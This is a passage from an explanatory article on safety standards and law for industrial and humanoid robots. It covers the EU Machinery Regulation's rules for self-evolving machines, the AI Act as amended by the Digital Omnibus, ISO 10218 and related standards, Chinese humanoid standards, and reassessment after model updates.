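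*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development of the standard began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. In mid-2026 ISO listed the standard as a committee draft under consultation. It still faces a wider round of comments and voting, so its requirements may change. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel European project that began on January 9, 2026.

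The draft covers only workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted, so a humanoid in a home or a shop is outside its scope. For non-industrial robots, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. That standard relies on stability tests for wheelchairs, and Prather and Keller note that these tests don't address machines that balance themselves.

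## Meeting the standards and the law

Most of the standards in the earlier sections are voluntary, but they still have legal consequences. In the European Union, following certain standards makes it easier for a manufacturer to show that a robot is legal. In the United States, ignoring a standard can count against an employer after an inspection or an accident.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

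EU law sets out in general terms what a machine has to achieve. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, but it does not specify distances or speeds. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must show that it meets every applicable requirement and then attach the CE marking.

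Harmonised standards supply the missing detail. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to draft a standard, assesses the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine following the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Manufacturers may use another method, but they must then show that it meets those requirements. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the European edition of the standard for industrial robots, describes itself as "one voluntary means of conforming".

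Despite the presumption, a national authority can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a robot that meets all the requirements if the authority finds that it endangers people.

According to IBF Solutions, the Commission cited both parts of the robot standard's 2025 edition under the old Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces that directive on January 20, 2027, so the citation is useful for only four and a half months. IBF Solutions also reports that the Commission is preparing a first list of standards under the new regulation. The list should include most of the standards cited under the directive and appear before the end of 2026.

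A requirement still applies even if no standard is cited for it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers in this position to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to consider the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

The duties fall on whoever counts as the manufacturer. The example arm on its own is usually "partly completed machinery", because it can't do a specific job until someone adds a gripper and a program. The integrator who turns it into a working installation is the manufacturer of the complete machine. A factory that builds the installation for its own use has the same duties.

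American law puts more of the burden on employers. Industrial robots need no official approval before sale, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty. It has general rules on guarding machines and disconnecting their power during maintenance, but none specifically for robots.

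To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA has to show that the employer or the industry recognized the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A consensus standard, which manufacturers, users and other experts have agreed on, can be evidence of both. If an employer lets the example arm run at full speed until a person is 0.5 m away, OSHA could point to the separation formula in the robot standard, which requires at least 1.31 m.

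### Which standard covers which robot

Which standard applies to a robot depends on what it does and where, not on what it looks like. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the same humanoid may come under different standards on a production line than as a service robot.

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | ISO 10218-1 for the robot, ISO 10218-2 for the installation | Revised in 2025 |
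| Driverless truck or mobile robot that carries goods | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Industrial robot that has to balance | ISO 25785-1 | Draft |
| Personal care robot | ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, revision in final approval in September 2026 |

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard now includes new robot classes, the rules from ISO/TS 15066, and guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand, which used to be in separate technical reports. Its functional safety requirements, which were only implicit in the old edition, are now explicit.

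According to a blog post by the American National Standards Institute, cybersecurity is another addition, to the extent that it affects safety. An intruder who changed the example arm's separation distance from 1.31 m to 0.31 m could cause a collision without breaking any component.

Several of the clauses ISO lists for Part 1 address problems from earlier sections. One covers payload settings, which affect how hard the example arm can brake. Another covers moving a robot without drive power, which may be the only way to free a hand trapped by an arm whose brakes have locked.

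The standard excludes many robots, including those for surgery, space, military use and consumer services. It also doesn't apply to robots made before its publication, as the Estonian standards body EVS (2025) points out, so for years factories will still contain robots built to the old rules.

The American version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, and the Canadian version is Z434. In February 2025, The Robot Report expected new editions of both later that year. The new American edition, R15.06-2025, is now out. An American employer and a German manufacturer can therefore work from largely the same technical rules, although the legal consequences differ.

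ISO 3691-4 covers both the driverless truck and the area it works in. A truck that reliably stops for people ahead can still crush someone against a wall if the passage is too narrow. If an integrator mounts the example arm on such a truck, ISO 10218 covers the arm and ISO 3691-4 the truck. The integrator also has to consider hazards that neither machine has alone, such as the arm swinging out while the truck is moving.

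ISO 13482 covers robots that assist or carry people, including mobile servant robots and wearable devices. A new edition, not yet published, is for service robots. Until it is published, a company that wants to sell a humanoid for homes has the 2014 edition to work from, which was written for quite different machines.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires of learned behaviour

The Machinery Regulation applies directly in every EU country from January 20, 2027. It has special rules for machines that can work with differing degrees of autonomy and whose behaviour or logic is "fully or partially self-evolving". Their control systems must meet three requirements:

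- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and keep the data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The movement space is the easier part of the first rule to meet. An engineer can draw a boundary and make the example arm brake early enough to stay inside it, at least 0.35 m before the edge at full speed. The task is harder to define for a robot that accepts spoken instructions. If the manufacturer defines it as carrying parts to a bench, the robot has to refuse when a worker asks it to cut open a box. The manufacturer could instead define the task as anything a user requests, but the risk assessment would then have to cover all those requests.

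The regulation also restricts what a robot may learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the robot nor its operators may change any setting or rule in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. The example arm may learn a faster route to the bench, but it may not learn to shorten its separation distance, even if workers usually step aside.

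The machine must keep a log of its safety software versions and of data about interventions in the machine for five years after each software update is uploaded. Decision data need to be kept for only one year, so an investigator who arrives 18 months after an accident could find out which software was running but perhaps not why the robot failed to stop.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". The term could be read narrowly, so that the special rules apply only to robots that keep learning at work, or more widely, so that they apply to any behaviour that came from machine learning. Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) would be covered only on the wider reading, because they learn before sale and then stay fixed until the developer sends an update. The wider reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a fixed network can also make mistakes that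 nobody predicted, but "evolving" doesn't normally describe something that stays the same.

### Stopping, walking and explaining

Other rules apply whether or not a robot learns. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the power to its motors. If it needs to keep the power on for operational reasons, it must monitor and maintain the stop. An emergency stop must be as quick as possible "without creating additional risks". Neither a loss of power nor a wireless failure may create a hazard. Ding and colleagues tested a wireless failure by disconnecting the Unitree G1's network.

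A humanoid that falls without power has difficulty meeting these rules. If current technology can't meet a requirement, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. It also exempts the travelling function of mobile machines from the general rules on stopping. Self-propelled machines must instead be able to slow down and stop safely under all the loads, speeds, floors and slopes for which they are intended. A manufacturer could therefore make compliance easier by allowing a humanoid to walk only on level floors.

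Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where a machine has a remote supervisor, that person may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when following the supervisor's orders, and it must not operate if the supervisory function is off.

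Robots with self-evolving behaviour must also, where relevant, tell operators what they are going to do and why. A VLA can describe its plan in a sentence, but that sentence may not match the motion its action decoder generates. A light that shows the arm's next direction might be more reliable, though it wouldn't explain why the arm is moving that way.

### Who has to assess the robot

A manufacturer can usually assess its own machine, but different rules apply to products on a two-part list. Products in Part A always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

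The example arm's installation could contain parts in each position:

| Part of the installation | Position on the list | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| VLA that moves the arm but has no safety function | Not listed | Manufacturer |
| Laser scanner that detects people | Part B | Manufacturer if it follows suitable standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Safety controller | Part B | Manufacturer if it follows suitable standards, otherwise a notified body |
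| Self-evolving neural network that detects people and triggers a stop | Part A | Notified body |

This gives companies another reason to keep learned models out of the safety function. A VLA with billions of parameters may not need outside assessment if a conventional scanner protects people from it, but a much smaller network that replaces the scanner would. If the learned safety system is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only the safety system.

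The criteria behind the list explain this apparently strict treatment. A product with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, it lacks suitable standards or the existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Both are currently true of learned safety functions. The Commission can move products between the two parts as the evidence changes.

Late standards could also affect conventional equipment. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's expert group on machinery, state that makers of Part B products need a notified body unless they fully apply standards covering all the relevant requirements. If the Official Journal doesn't cite such standards in time, an ordinary laser scanner would need outside assessment.

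### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own rules for high-risk systems. AI in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs third-party assessment. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people. A VLA might therefore qualify as a safety component, but it wouldn't be high-risk for this reason unless the robot also needed third-party assessment.

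A manufacturer of a learned safety system would originally have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

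| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| December 2, 2027 | The AI Act's rules start to apply to sensitive uses, such as emotion recognition |
| August 2, 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

For up to 18 months after January 2027, a learned safety system may therefore need assessment by a notified body before the detailed AI requirements exist. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, which give a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. But these standards have been late, which is one reason the EU gives for postponing the AI Act's own high-risk rules.

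*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle not have to go through two separate assessments. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. If the new requirements only repeat the AI Act's general wording, manufacturers will still have to work out what "accuracy" means for a robot's person detector.

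The exemption covers only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. If a service robot also recognises people's emotions, that function can be high-risk in its own right, and the AI Act's rules for it apply from December 2027.

### China's standards for humanoids

China is writing standards specifically for humanoid robots. A draft guideline from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that the public could comment on the draft from August 25 to September 23, 2026. The standards would cover testing, key technologies, uses, safety and ethics. They would also include methods for grading humanoids' abilities and a system for giving each robot a unique identifier.

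China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids that autumn, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). They cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and simulation testing platforms, and take effect on April 1, 2027. The perception standard is recommended, not mandatory. It is meant to make products easier to compare, and robot makers including Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped draft it.

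Judging by those topics, none of the six has safety as its main subject. A standard way to measure a robot's perception would still be useful for safety. An integrator can calculate a separation distance from how far away and how quickly a humanoid can detect a person, but this is difficult if every manufacturer measures detection differently.

The Chinese approach produces common tests early, while the technology is still changing, but a standard risks favouring designs that its drafters already sell. Xinhua also reports a government programme to regularly deploy humanoids in representative settings by the end of 2026, three months before the first six standards take effect.

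### From legal requirements to control theory

Many of the Machinery Regulation's requirements correspond to ideas from the earlier sections. The matches below are an interpretation, since the regulation doesn't use the vocabulary of control theory:

| Legal requirement | Counterpart in control engineering | What the counterpart doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the defined movement space | Constraint set, with a controlled-invariant set inside it | Failed sensors and brakes |
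| Stay within the defined task | None | |
| Keep people from reaching moving parts | Separation distance or control barrier function | People who move faster than assumed |
| Prevent dangerous contact | Limits on force, pressure and speed | People unlike those in the pain experiments |
| Keep protective devices working, or stop | Protective stop with a backup controller, such as full braking | Hands already trapped |
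| Stop in an emergency without adding risks | Set of states from which the backup works | Floors and loads outside the model |
| Prevent faults from creating hazards | PFH and performance level | Mistakes by a network that is working normally |
| Prevent dangerous changes to safety settings | Filter whose settings the policy can't change | Settings that were wrong from the start |
| Record safety decisions | None, though a filter can log its interventions | |
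| Explain planned actions | None | |

The law is often worded more strictly than engineering can achieve. The regulation states that a fault in the control system shall not lead to a hazardous situation, with no exception for rare faults, but a safety function at PL d may fail dangerously up to once in a million hours. A manufacturer who achieves the performance level in a cited harmonised standard is still presumed to meet the absolute rule.

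The rule on the movement space nearly requires forward invariance, since the robot must never leave that space. But neither the regulation's rules for control systems and autonomous mobile machines nor the clause headings of ISO 10218-1 require a proof of invariance. A manufacturer may show compliance in other ways, for example with a mechanical stop that blocks the arm at the boundary.

A proof alone wouldn't show conformity either. An engineer can prove that the barrier p − v²/(2a) keeps the example arm from hitting a person who stands still, assuming the brakes deliver the expected deceleration. The manufacturer would still have to deal with a frozen scanner, an overweight part, a network intruder, foreseeable misuse and unclear instructions. The proof could support one part of the technical documentation, and engineers could use its list of assumptions to identify which sensors and brakes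 have to be reliable.

### Numbers, methods or outcomes

A rule can set a numerical limit, such as the 250 mm/s maximum speed for a Class I robot. It can prescribe a method, such as a risk assessment or a PFH calculation. Or it can require an outcome, such as preventing dangerous contact, and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it.

Numerical limits are easy to check and apply equally to every company. A small integrator can measure a robot's speed but may not be able to afford a study of how people get hurt. However, numerical limits can be wrong and slow to change. Behrens and Pliske reported evidence in 2019 that the limit for impacts to the chest is too high, yet the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 still repeats it in an informative annex. Numerical limits also suit some machines better than others. For example, force limits for robot arms may not suit humanoids.

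Methods adapt more easily to a new robot, but two competent people can follow the same method and reach different answers. A method can also give a false sense of safety, as with the inadequate distance rule that Huang and colleagues derived from a safety standard.

Rules about outcomes can still apply when technology changes. The requirement to prevent dangerous contact makes as much sense for a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) as for a robot from the 1990s. However, a manufacturer can't easily predict whether an authority will agree that a robot meets such a requirement. Le Fil Robotique warns companies planning to buy humanoids in 2027 that no harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of walking humanoids.

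Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, the head of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to favour industry-led safety standards over binding regulation. Manufacturers know the machines best, and a committee can usually change a standard faster than a parliament can change a law. But Agility sells humanoids and would benefit from lighter rules, and the revision of ISO 10218 took eight years.

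The EU's approach of setting required outcomes in law and numerical limits in standards seems the best of these options for hazards that engineers can measure. An employer can check a separation distance with a tape measure, and a committee can correct it without changing the law. It would be too early to set fixed numbers for hazards such as a spilled cup or a dangerous instruction. A pass mark of 90% on a benchmark could be easy to check but a poor guide to how the robot behaves in a particular kitchen. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to publish their test conditions and report failures, which would provide the data for better limits later.

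### After a model update

Developers may retrain a robot's model every few weeks, whereas a conventional machine can run the same program for years. The Machinery Regulation addresses changes after sale through the idea of a substantial modification. A physical or digital change is substantial only if all of these are true:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
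- It makes extra protection necessary, either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine and must reassess it. Only private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

Suppose a factory installs another company's model on the example arm, and the arm starts picking up parts 6.7 kg heavier than before. Its braking weakens, and the required separation distance grows from 1.31 m to 2.27 m. If the factory has to add a second scanner and reprogram the safety controller, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only has to enlarge the existing scanner's zone, the definition may not cover the change, because the factory adds no guard or device. The risk is the same in both cases,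 so the definition is a poor guide to which updates need a new safety check.

One could argue for a full reassessment after every update, because training that fixes one mistake can introduce another. The old test results may no longer apply, even if the developer changed only a small part of the training data.

But frequent re-assessment could also make robots less safe. A company that discovers a dangerous error might have to leave the faulty model running while it waits for approval. It might also save up its corrections for one large update a year, which would be harder to test than several small ones. Testing alone can't realistically prove PL d for every new version, so a strict rule might stop companies from updating their models.

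It makes more sense to base the re-assessment on what the model does. If a learned model performs a safety function, each new version should repeat the safety tests. Under the usual EU procedure for examining a product type, the manufacturer already has to tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity and get further approval. If the model only moves the robot, and an independent monitor protects people, a shorter check should be enough for collisions. The manufacturer would confirm that the loads, speeds, tools and tasks are still within the original risk assessment, and that the new model doesn't trigger the protective stop much more often.

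The shorter check doesn't work for hazards that the monitor can't detect. A scanner will stop the example arm before it hits a person, whichever model is running, but it won't detect that the new version hands over knives blade first. For tasks with such hazards, the developer has to test the model itself after every update.
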